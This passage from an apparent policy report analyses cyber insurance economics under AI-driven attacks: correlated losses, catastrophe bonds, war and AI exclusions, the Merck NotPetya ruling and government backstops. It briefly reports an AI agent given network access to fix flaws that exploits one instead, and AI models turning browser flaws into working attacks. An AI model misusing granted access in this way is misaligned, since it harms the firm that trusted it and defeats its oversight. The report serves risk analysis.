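Now suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software, and that each customer then has a one-in-ten chance of a claim. Such an event would bring about 1,000 extra claims, so the possibility of one raises the mean from 100 claims a year to 120. The 1-in-200 result rises far more, to about 1,120 claims, because an average of four years in 200 include an event and a quarter of those years exceed that number.

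Suppose instead that no common event occurs, but ordinary claims become twice as frequent just after the insurer sets its prices. The insurer then collects USD 167 million in premiums and pays USD 200 million in claims, a loss ratio of 120%.

An insurer can also be unsure of the rate itself. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1%, but the insurer has to prepare for the worse case.

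| Assumption | Average claims a year | 1-in-200 year | Average loss ratio at the original premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims at a known 1% rate | 100 | 126 | 60% |
| Frequency doubles before renewal | 200 | 236 | 120% |
| 2% yearly chance of a common event | 120 | 1,120 | 72% |
| Rate is either 0.5% or 1.5% | 100 | 178 | 60% |

The doubling hurts the insurer most in an average year, but the insurer can make up for it by doubling the premium at renewal. Even a 1-in-200 year would then cost the insurer less than it collects in premiums.

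The common event has little effect in an average year. A premium of USD 20,000 brings the loss ratio back to 60%. But in the 1-in-200 year, the insurer would owe USD 1.12 billion and have USD 200 million in premiums, so it would need about USD 920 million from its own capital or from reinsurers. If the providers of that money want a 10% annual return for putting it at risk, each customer's premium rises by USD 9,200.

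An insurer can't solve this problem by taking on more customers. If customers' losses were independent, growing from 10,000 to 20,000 customers would reduce losses in the 1-in-200 year from 26% above the average to 18% above it. With the common event, they would still be more than nine times the average, because a larger portfolio also has more customers using the same software.

Even a perfect security score for every customer would not show an insurer how their losses are connected. In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) predicted which of about 111,000 computers in 23 organisations would be part of a security incident the following week. Given one computer that was part of an incident and one that was not, their model ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. To estimate the worst total for an organisation, however, they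 would also need to know how incidents on different computers are connected, and they left modelling dependence that changes over time to future work.

### Which of these effects AI plausibly causes

The clearest effect of AI is more attacks, since agents now run intrusions that used to need a person at each step. As long as these attacks hit firms one at a time, they mainly raise loss frequency, and insurers can price that increase once they notice it.

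AI could also make losses more correlated. Currat and colleagues describe a future AI model that exploits unpatched flaws in widely used software and causes losses at thousands of insured organisations at once. Until now, criminals who found such a flaw could attack only a limited number of victims before firms installed the patch, because people had to run each intrusion and negotiate each ransom. If agents take over that work, the same flaw could produce many more victims. Firms are also coming to depend on the same few AI providers, whose failure could interrupt many businesses at the same time.

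Events that hit many policyholders at once can also happen without AI. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 was an accident. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. After a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, the investment firm Euler ILS Partners estimated insured losses at between USD 100 million and USD 1 billion (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). The upper figure is about 6% of a year's global cyber premiums, so the industry could absorb it. The tenfold range suggests that insurers know little about their losses even after an event.

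AI's most immediate effect may be to make insurers' estimates less reliable, which can happen without any additional claims. Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, whereas its successor, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. An insurer that set its 2026 prices from 2025 claims had no data on attackers with such a tool, so its prices could be too low. They could also be too high, because defenders such as Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws, have the tool too. An insurer that does not know which rate applies holds more capital, as in the last row of the table.

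### How cyber losses have changed over time

Cyber losses were already growing before attackers had much help from AI. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) analysed three databases of incidents at firms and public bodies, the largest with 111,253 cases, mostly American. It found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, with no significant change in the growth pattern. The typical loss had not grown, partly because the number of small losses was rising too.

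Eling and colleagues also corrected for reporting delay, since many incidents come to light long after they happen. If the number of incidents rises from 80 one year to 100 the next, but 20 of the later ones are still undiscovered when the insurer sets its prices, the insurer counts 80 in both years and sees no growth. With the correction, they found that incidents were increasing much faster than in the raw data.

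The sizes of the losses also make averages unreliable. The chance that a loss exceeds a very large amount x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. If the index is 1 and one incident in 100 costs more than USD 1 million, then one in 1,000 costs more than USD 10 million and one in 10,000 more than USD 100 million. Each tenfold increase in size adds about USD 23,000 to the expected cost of an incident, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. Eling and colleagues found an index of 1 or lower in most of their data, and the index for malicious incidents was falling, which means that extreme losses were becoming relatively more common.

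All real losses are finite, and coverage limits protect insurers from the largest ones. But these limits apply to each policy separately, so they do not restrict how many policies one event can hit.

The databases are incomplete. Victims rarely publicise small incidents, and in the largest database the researchers knew the financial loss for only 5,789 incidents. Still, if growth has been steady for twenty years, insurers can build it into their prices, so AI would cause them more trouble if it broke the trend than if it continued it.

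### Why capital for cyber risk is scarce

In their 2024 study of supply, Eling and colleagues also measured how insurers' reliance on capital from within their own groups affects the supply of cyber cover. After the 2017 tax reform made it more expensive to pass risk to affiliates abroad, cyber premiums at the insurers most exposed to the change grew 14% more slowly in 2018, 30% more slowly in 2019 and 22% more slowly in 2020 than at less exposed ones. They found no significant effect on other kinds of insurance, which suggests that cyber cover is unusually sensitive to the supply of internal capital.

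They then tested why outside reinsurers charge so much. Reinsurance cost more for insurers that did a larger share of their business in cyber and for those with less expertise. The researchers measured expertise by how often an insurer filed updates to its cyber products with regulators. Insurers passed this cost on to customers. Between 2015 and 2022, the median insurer collected USD 2.29 in premiums for each dollar of claims and legal costs on policies covering only cyber risk, compared with USD 1.09 in the broader class of liability insurance.

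Uncertainty about AI could therefore make insurance more expensive or harder to get even if attacks did not increase. In the example portfolio, uncertainty about the rate adds 52 claims to the 1-in-200 year, which requires another USD 52 million in reserve.

### The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021

The ransomware surge is the best test so far of whether insurers can adapt. Eling and colleagues used filings that insurers must make to US regulators. These are their figures for policies covering only cyber risk, with the average premium calculated from the totals:

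| Year | Average insurer's loss ratio | Claims per 100 policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 6.2 | USD 7,900 |
| 2020 | 44% | 6.3 | USD 8,200 |
| 2021 | 55% | 5.2 | USD 12,000 |
| 2022 | 42% | 4.6 | USD 15,000 |

Claims became more expensive in those years but not more frequent, and in 2020 insurers absorbed most of the increase because premiums barely moved. In 2021 prices rose by more than 25% on average in each quarter, according to a brokers' association survey cited in AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*, which is enough to more than double a price over the year. Total US cyber premiums grew by 61% that year to roughly USD 6.5 billion, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators.

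The insurers remained profitable. AM Best estimated their combined ratio (claims plus running costs, divided by premiums) at 91.8 for 2021, which means a profit of about 8 cents per dollar of premiums. The ratio was 98.8 on policies covering only cyber risk, close to breaking even. The number of these policies rose from about 200,000 in 2020 to 340,000 in 2022.

The ransomware episode supports the view that insurers can reprice after a shock, but it took them at least a year. A fall in ransomware claims in 2022 and insurers' tighter security conditions also helped. The episode did not test a single event that hits many firms at once, because most of the gangs extorted firms separately.

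### Prices and claims in 2026

US cyber insurers' loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge, while prices in early 2026 fell for an eighth quarter in a row, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The NAIC calls this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", when cover was scarce and expensive.

Price cuts account for some of the rise in the loss ratio. Claims cost about 9% more per dollar of premium than a year earlier. US rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. If the average price in 2025 was 5% lower than the year before, the cost of claims for the same amount of cover rose by only about 3%.

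The number of claims is harder to interpret. US insurers received 56,323 in 2025, up 20%, but the number of policies rose by 33%. Most of the new policies were endorsements, small amounts of cyber cover added to other business insurance. Endorsements make up 63% of policies but 4% of premiums, so claims per policy are a poor measure of how often attackers succeed.

Chubb's figures, which the NAIC cites, are more informative because they separate large firms from small ones. Among customers with revenue of at least USD 1 billion, claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average cost per claim doubled to USD 4.4 million, so the total cost per 100 policies rose from about USD 33 million to USD 44 million. For small and midsize firms, the average claim fell from USD 215,000 to USD 142,000. If automated attacks were spreading widely, the first sign would probably be many more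 claims from ordinary firms. Fewer but more expensive claims from very large companies fit better with Chubb's own explanation, which is business interruption and lawsuits.

Even so, the market may be weaker than its average loss ratio suggests. Beazley reported a ratio of only 16% after moving a block of business from an offshore entity to the United States. Without Beazley, the market's ratio would be about 56%. The rating agency AM Best also sees signs of adverse development, meaning claims turn out to cost more than insurers had set aside, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

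Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary state-licensed insurers avoid, may be the most exposed to such surprises. They have paid out a smaller share of premiums than licensed insurers since 2021. But when AM Best includes money set aside for unsettled claims, their loss ratio for 2025 is higher, at 55.9% against 50.2%, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Part of the 2025 losses is still an estimate because lawsuits over data breaches can take years to settle.

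Fred Eslami of AM Best told Reinsurance News that large companies with sophisticated defences have moved some or all of their cyber risk to captives, which are insurers that they own. The remaining pool of customers may be riskier than the one that produced the insurers' past claims.

This is not a crisis. If running costs take 30% of premiums, insurers break even at a loss ratio of 70%, so at 2025 prices claims could rise by about a third before the average insurer lost money. Each further price cut reduces that margin.

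### Catastrophe bonds after Claude Mythos

Insurers can also use a catastrophe bond to pass investors the risk of one event hitting many policyholders at once. Investors put up, say, USD 200 million and receive interest that includes a payment for the risk. If an event costs more than an agreed threshold, called the attachment point, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond matures.

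The early bonds were expensive. Investors in one, Matterhorn Re 2023-1, expected to lose 1.72% a year on average and demanded 12%, about seven times as much, according to Artemis, a news service covering these bonds. The sellers had first offered 10% to 11%. The difference between the 12% and the expected loss paid investors for tying up their money and for the chance that the loss estimate was badly wrong.

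That extra charge has since shrunk. Insurers placed USD 450 million of cyber bonds in the last quarter of 2025, and executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranges such deals, saw little or no premium left for novelty, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*. AM Best thinks some of it remains.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 does not appear to have frightened investors away. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that in September, Brittany Baker of the modelling company CyberCube said investors wanted more cyber bonds than insurers were offering, and attributed the shortage to cheap ordinary reinsurance. *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* (Willard, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P also explains the market's small size by ample reinsurance,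 and expects growth if reinsurance becomes scarce. In November, Beazley returned to investors for at least USD 200 million, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026).

The investment manager Man Group argued in July that existing cyber catastrophe bonds should withstand turbulence from Mythos and similar models, because the bonds have high attachment points and pay out only when a single event crosses that threshold (Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

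This is much more reassuring for investors than for insurers. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 customers has a bond that pays when one event costs it more than USD 300 million. If the frequency of ordinary claims doubles, the insurer pays an extra USD 100 million and the bond contributes nothing, because no single event caused the losses. Investors can therefore stay calm about Mythos even if they expect it to increase the number of attacks. They should worry if AI makes a single event that hits many customers at once more likely, and Man Group's argument is less reassuring in that case.

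### Can insurers simply reprice?

Insurers reply that most cyber policies last a year, so they can correct mistakes quickly. They have also limited their exposure to old incidents. By 2022, 96% of policies covering only cyber risk were claims-made, which means they cover incidents reported during the policy period. Occurrence policies instead cover incidents that happened during the period, however late they are reported. With claims-made policies, insurers can therefore stop taking new claims on a badly priced year once it ends.

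Repricing still leaves the insurer a step behind if losses keep growing. Chubb acknowledges that premiums lag the actual cost of claims. If an insurer bases each year's premium on the previous year's claims and aims for a loss ratio of 60%, steady growth in claims produces the following results:

| Yearly growth in claims | Loss ratio every year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% |
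| 100% | 120% |

The insurer in the last row loses money every year even though it doubles its prices annually. It could avoid this by pricing in the expected growth, but then it would have to charge more than rivals who expect less growth. Insurers could raise prices together in 2021 because they had all just suffered the same losses, but in 2026 a cautious insurer would have to raise its prices while others cut theirs.

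Repricing works worst after a common event. To recover USD 920 million over five years, the insurer would have to charge each of its 10,000 customers an extra USD 18,400 a year, almost doubling the USD 20,000 premium. A new competitor with no past losses to recover could undercut it. Prices might still rise sharply if the event had hit the whole industry, because capital would be scarce, but that would help only the insurers that survived.

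Scenario models are meant to address this problem in advance. A modelling company lists possible events, such as a cloud outage or a ransomware outbreak, and estimates which of an insurer's customers each would affect. It then simulates thousands of years of such events to produce a distribution of losses. This is better than extrapolating from past claims, because no truly systemic cyber event has yet occurred.

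The result depends heavily on the probability modellers assign to each event. In the example portfolio, if an event that hits many policyholders at once has a yearly probability of 1%, the 1-in-200 year has about 1,100 claims. If the probability is 0.4%, the event is expected less than once in 200 years and the figure falls to about 131. Insurers could hardly tell these probabilities apart from experience, because the chance of seeing no event in thirty years is 74% if the yearly probability is 1% and 89% if it is 0.4%.

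Experts disagree about these probabilities. After testing British insurers against three cyber scenarios in 2022, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority called on the market to reach a consensus on how likely the extreme losses were. Currat and colleagues note that the main catastrophe models, supplied by three companies, can give different results for the same portfolio. They add that it is unclear whether poor data lead insurers to charge too much or too little, and they doubt that existing stress tests account for a single AI model exploiting thousands of flaws in connected systems.

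The models also take time to update. CyberCube plans to revise its model of ordinary losses in late 2026 and its catastrophe model in mid-2027, more than a year after Mythos was announced. Insurers can adjust their assumptions sooner, but they would be replacing the modellers' judgement with their own.

Scenario models are more useful for showing how many of an insurer's customers rely on the same supplier, which the insurer can check, than for estimating how often that supplier will fail. If the insurer in the example limited its exposure so that the common event hit one customer in 20, the event would cause 500 extra claims instead of 1,000, however likely the event was. To do this, the insurer would have to turn away some customers who use popular software or exclude the event from their policies.

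## Exclusions, coverage limits and government backstops

Insurers handle losses they cannot estimate mainly by excluding them from the contract or capping what they will pay. Unclear exclusions weaken a firm's incentive to defend itself, though clear ones don't necessarily, and much of the wording on state-backed attacks and AI is unclear. A government backstop, a public promise to cover insured losses above a set size, could make the largest losses insurable, but it would not help firms that have no insurance.

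### NotPetya and the Merck ruling

On 27 June 2017 the American drug company Merck lost control of much of its computer network. Attackers had broken into a Ukrainian accounting software company and hidden malware, later named NotPetya, in its updates. Merck received the updates through a server in Ukraine. The malware infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

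Merck claimed USD 1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered damage to data and had no exclusion for cyberattacks. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an old exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultants concluded that the attackers very likely worked for Russia, but Merck disputed this.

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled for Merck in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) without deciding who was responsible for the attack. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian software firm and its civilian customers did not qualify even if a government had ordered it. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the trial judge had pointed out that insurers had known about cyberattacks for years without changing the wording. About USD 700 million of cover depended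 on the result.

The ruling is a limited precedent. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion could apply to, and the remaining insurers settled just before a hearing in the state's Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), thinks an English court might well decide differently, partly because insurers have since rewritten many policies with cyberattacks in mind.

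The case also showed insurers the danger of silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may have to pay for it. A property insurer that had never priced a worldwide malware outbreak could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for one. Lloyd's, the London marketplace where many specialist insurers do business, responded by requiring its insurers to state in each kind of policy whether cyber losses are covered.

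### What the newer war clauses exclude

Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks. Lloyd's explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that such attacks may aim to disrupt a whole country and so cause losses to many policyholders at once. Insurers can choose among several approved approaches to the exclusion.

The strictest, such as the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes every cyber operation by a state, however small. A narrower clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, excludes three things:

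- losses from war, meaning armed conflict involving physical force
- losses from a cyber operation carried out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one
- losses from a cyber operation that does major harm to a state's essential services, security or defence.

The third exclusion has an exception for computers outside the damaged state. If NotPetya had badly damaged only Ukraine, that exception would protect Merck's claim for its computers elsewhere. The second exclusion has no such exception. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, so an insurer could argue that NotPetya was part of a war and refuse to pay for Merck's computers in any country.

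No court has yet tested the threshold for major harm. Simmons & Simmons ask how long a country's security would have to be impaired, and whether a quick recovery would restore the cover. The Lloyd's Market Association gives no assurance that its model clauses will work as exclusions. An insurer also has to match its wording to its reinsurer's, because it would have to bear any loss that it covers but its reinsurer excludes. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *Model State-Backed Cyber War Exclusion Clauses for Cyber Treaty Reinsurance* (2024), one clause excludes all state cyber operations and another lets the reinsurer follow the insurer's own approved wording.

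### Proving who attacked

An insurer can rely on a war clause only if it can show that a state was responsible. In an earlier version of the Lloyd's Market Association wording, the main test was whether the government of the country containing the damaged computers had blamed another state. The current version requires both sides to consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement. Under a clause from Munich Re (2023), the insurer must prove state responsibility with other evidence if the government cannot name a culprit or takes too long. All of these wordings place the burden of proof on the insurer.

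Shared AI tools make it harder for insurers to prove that a state was behind an attack. Investigators have often recognised a group by its own malware, its working hours or its habits inside a network. But an agent that anyone can download, such as ARTEX, leaves much the same traces whoever runs it, and it works around the clock. If state hackers used such a tool in 20 intrusions and criminals used it in 180, there would be only a 10% chance, based on the tool's traces alone, that a state was behind any one of them. An insurer in a civil court generally has to show that its exclusion more likely than not applies, so it would need other evidence, such as what the attackers did with the stolen data, or intelligence that governments hold and may not publish.

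This tends to help policyholders in court, but a firm whose systems are down needs money within days. Simmons & Simmons expect some insurers to pay the initial response costs while reserving the right to refuse the rest. A company in that position cannot safely count on the insurer's money when deciding how many specialists to hire.

### When the infrastructure fails

Cyber policies also commonly exclude losses from the failure of power, telecommunications or core internet services that the policyholder does not run. If hackers shut down the grid, the payroll bureau might lose a week's income even though nobody attacked its computers, and its policy would pay nothing. Insurers exclude such failures because nearly all their customers in a region would claim at once.

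The boundary is less clear for cloud services. A policy may treat a cloud provider as an ordinary supplier and cover its outages, or include it in the definition of infrastructure. Under one approach that Lloyd's permits for state-backed attacks, broad damage to infrastructure is also part of the test for exclusion.

The exclusion gives the bureau some reason to prepare, since it can buy a generator or keep a second internet connection. But the bureau can't make the grid operator more secure, and the operator does not bear its customers' lost income. Moving the loss from the insurer to the bureau therefore puts little pressure on the operator, which is best able to prevent the loss.

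### The newer AI exclusions

Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that they remove, in different combinations, general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

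These are counts of permissions, not of exclusions that insurers have put into policies. The forms also apply to general liability insurance, so they don't change the cyber policy that pays a hacked firm for investigators and lost income. Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, says it will keep covering conventional cyber incidents that AI causes. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions for a failure of one AI model that affects many customers.

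Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh argued against broad AI exclusions because AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of many losses, so excluding it would lead to disputes and gaps in cover (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by selling cover, but the argument is sound for cyberattacks, because insurers and policyholders would have to argue over whether AI played a part, and investigators often cannot find the evidence to settle that.

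### Insurers that exclude, cover or stay silent

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the think tank RAND examined insurers' regulatory filings. Hinton (2026) summarises the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI losses. W. R. Berkley filed the broadest exclusion, which applies to a company's use, development and deployment of AI and even its public statements about it. Others expressly cover some AI losses. Coalition's cyber policy includes AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes. The largest group of insurers neither covers nor excludes AI by name.

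RAND used filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI, but inferred by elimination which ones don't mention it. The same insurer can also exclude AI in one kind of policy and not mention it in another, and RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions. Its main conclusion doesn't depend on a precise count. A policy that doesn't mention AI might still pay, but a claim is more likely to lead to a dispute.

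The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, makes a similar claim. It estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent policies, where it is largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some in the industry regard such warnings as a sales campaign. The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are also less worried. They note that liability policies already cover AI silently and expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did.

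*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps the market in more detail, checking 55 AI-related threats, from manipulated chatbots to deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
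|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | – |

On this count, cover is more common than silence, which seems to contradict RAND, but the two studies count different things. Of the 26 items on the map, 14 are specialist AI products or additions, however few customers they have, while a single row represents ordinary cyber insurance from all the large insurers. Four products account for 137 of the 243 "covered" entries. RAND looked at insurers, so its findings are closer to what a typical firm holds.

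Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they describe the resulting share as an upper bound. Their most useful finding is that no public product on the map covers the losses that would build up across insurers if a widely used AI model failed.

### One intrusion, seven outcomes

Suppose an AI agent enters the payroll bureau's network through a flaw in its remote-access device, copies the payroll records and locks the files. The bureau's costs are USD 250,000, as in the earlier ransomware attack, and its retention is USD 10,000. What the insurer owes depends on the wording and on facts that the bureau may never learn:

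| Who was responsible | Relevant wording | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | No mention of AI | USD 240,000 |
| A foreign state | Excludes only attacks that do major harm to a state | USD 240,000 |
| A foreign state, which also crippled the country's banks in the same operation | Excludes only attacks that do major harm to a state | Nothing |
| A foreign state | Excludes all state-backed attacks | Nothing |
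| Criminals | Excludes any loss arising from AI | Nothing, if the insurer can prove AI's part |
| Criminals, who hit thousands of firms through the same flaw | Pays at most USD 100,000 for a widespread event | USD 100,000 |
| Nobody outside: the bureau's own AI agent did the damage with access that the bureau gave it | Covers unauthorised access | Disputed |

The last row follows an example in Claims Journal, in which a company gives an AI agent access to its network to fix flaws and the agent exploits one instead. Many policies pay only after a security event such as a hack or unauthorised access, and this case may involve neither.

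The bureau's defences are the same in every row. These clauses make payment depend on the attacker's identity, tools or other victims, whereas a discount or a condition of cover depends on something the firm can improve.

### What exclusions do to the incentive to take care

An excluded loss falls on the firm, which should make it more careful. Suppose a fifth of the bureau's 1-in-100 annual risk comes from attacks that its policy excludes. The monitoring service now saves the insurer USD 960 a year instead of USD 1,200, which lowers the largest discount the insurer can offer. But the bureau saves more in uninsured losses, so its total gain from monitoring is still USD 1,250.

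That result holds only if the bureau knows about the exclusion. If it thinks it has full cover, it values the service at only USD 1,010, which is the USD 960 discount plus USD 50 from its retention. Overlooking or misunderstanding the exclusion therefore weakens the bureau's incentive by about a fifth. Uncertain wording has a similar effect on any firm that assumes the insurer will pay.

When a policy is silent on AI, the underwriter may not have decided whether it covers a company's AI agents, and so has no reason to ask what those agents can access. The company then gets no advice about the agents and no discount for restricting them. CSIS makes a related criticism of exclusions, which it says amount to regulating "by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes a risk gives up the chance to demand precautions in return for cover.

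### How the American terrorism programme shares losses

Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the cost of a large attack. In 2019 Congress renewed the programme until the end of 2027.

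The government shares losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed USD 200 million. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered kinds of insurance. Above that, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%, until total losses reach USD 100 billion in a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance, but the Treasury must recover its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, except after the largest attacks.

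The insurer with 10,000 customers and USD 200 million in yearly premiums would have a deductible of USD 40 million. If a certified attack cost it USD 1 billion, it would pay the USD 40 million plus 20% of the remaining USD 960 million, for a total of USD 232 million. The government would pay the other USD 768 million.

### Whether the programme reaches cyberattacks

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program includes standalone cyber policies. However, the programme pays only for attacks certified as terrorism, and the Treasury certified none in its first two decades. To qualify, an attack must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and the attackers must be trying to coerce the American public or influence the government. A ransomware attack on thousands of firms would probably not qualify, however much damage it did, if the attackers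 only wanted money. The US Government Accountability Office made the same point in 2022 and recommended that federal agencies assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks need a separate insurance response.

State-backed attacks are more likely to involve coercion, but the war clauses exclude many of them. The government shares only losses that the insurer owes, so it would pay nothing for an excluded attack. A cyber backstop would therefore need rules about what insurers may exclude.

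Several proposals aim to fill the gap in coverage, including FDD's plan for public reinsurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled partly on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor operators buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves. CSIS would hold the backstop in reserve while the government builds an incident database and licenses independent bodies to verify companies' safeguards. Britain's Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer with government support, follows a different model and charges insurers premiums in advance.

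### The case for a cyber backstop

Swiss Re argues that the most extreme cyber losses could exceed what private insurers and reinsurers can carry. As a reinsurer, it would benefit from handing those losses to the state, but the earlier example supports a version of its claim. The insurer in that example needed USD 920 million of outside money for a 1-in-200 year, which added USD 9,200 to each customer's premium. Almost all of that need came from one common event. If the government shared the event's cost on the terrorism programme's terms, the insurer would need only about USD 152 million, and the amount added to each premium would fall to about USD 1,520.

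The government would expect to pay about USD 15 million a year, since the event has a 2% annual chance of costing it USD 768 million. It could charge the insurer that amount, which the insurer could pay from premiums it no longer needed for those claims. The remaining saving exists because the government can borrow after the event instead of keeping the money ready. But taxpayers would carry a risk for which investors wanted USD 77 million a year, and the charge would be too low if the annual chance were actually 4%. Even with a backstop, nobody can estimate this probability.

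### Does a backstop weaken care?

Critics object that insurers and firms will be less careful if the public pays for the worst losses. Under the terrorism programme's terms, a backstop would not cover ordinary claims, so an insurer would have as much reason as before to press the bureau to use multifactor login. It would have much less reason to limit how many customers depend on the same software. Halving the number of customers hit by the common event would save the insurer about USD 500 million without a backstop but only USD 100 million with one, because the other 80% of the saving would go to the government.

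Supporters reply that the state can make minimum security a condition of protection. For example, it could cover only policies that require multifactor login on every account and quick repair of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This might even strengthen defence, because an insurer that dropped the requirements to win customers would lose the backstop.

The reply works only if someone checks the controls before the attack. If a government found out afterwards that firms had given false answers about their controls, it would have to pay anyway or let thousands of firms fail during a national emergency, and firms could guess that it would pay. Minimum controls at each firm also do little about firms' shared dependence on the same suppliers, since a well-run payroll bureau can still lose its software when the supplier goes down. Conditions on insurers would address that more directly.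 The government could require insurers to report how many customers rely on each major supplier, and charge them more for protection as that number rises.

### Rescue without a plan

Britain had no such arrangement when a cyberattack hit Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks from the start of September, and it reportedly had no cyber insurance. Thousands of businesses in its supply chain and dealer network lost income. The government announced its £1.5 billion loan guarantee about four weeks after the shutdown began.

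The guarantee had advantages over an insurance payout. It costs taxpayers nothing if the company repays the loan. The company also still bears its own loss, so it has a strong reason to avoid another attack. But ministers designed the guarantee in the middle of the crisis and had little room to bargain for better security. Suppliers benefited only to the extent that the carmaker paid them sooner. The payroll bureau could not expect similar help, because the failure of a 30-person firm would not threaten a region's economy. Large employers may now reasonably expect a rescue, which weakens their reason to insure.

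A backstop like the terrorism programme would not have helped here either. It reimburses insurers, so an uninsured company gets nothing, and extortion by criminals would probably not qualify. The loss was also not clearly too large for private insurers. The estimated £1.9 billion includes the losses of other firms and equals roughly a sixth of a year's global cyber premiums, while Merck alone once had up to USD 1.75 billion of property cover. The problem was that the carmaker, and probably most of its smaller suppliers, were not insured against the loss. A backstop might have persuaded more of them to buy cover by making it cheaper, but only a requirement to insure, or direct public cover, would have protected the rest.

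## Liability of hacked firms and software makers

A right to sue could help uninsured victims such as Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers and push those who can prevent attacks to do so. But victims of cyberattacks usually recover too little for lawsuits to have much effect on security. The best-studied legal duty, which requires firms to tell people that criminals may have their data, seems to have improved firms' defences only slightly. New European rules remove several obstacles to suing software makers, but mainly for consumers.

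### When liability makes a fix worthwhile

Courts mostly use one of two standards. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A common economic test treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its product or activity causes, however careful it was.

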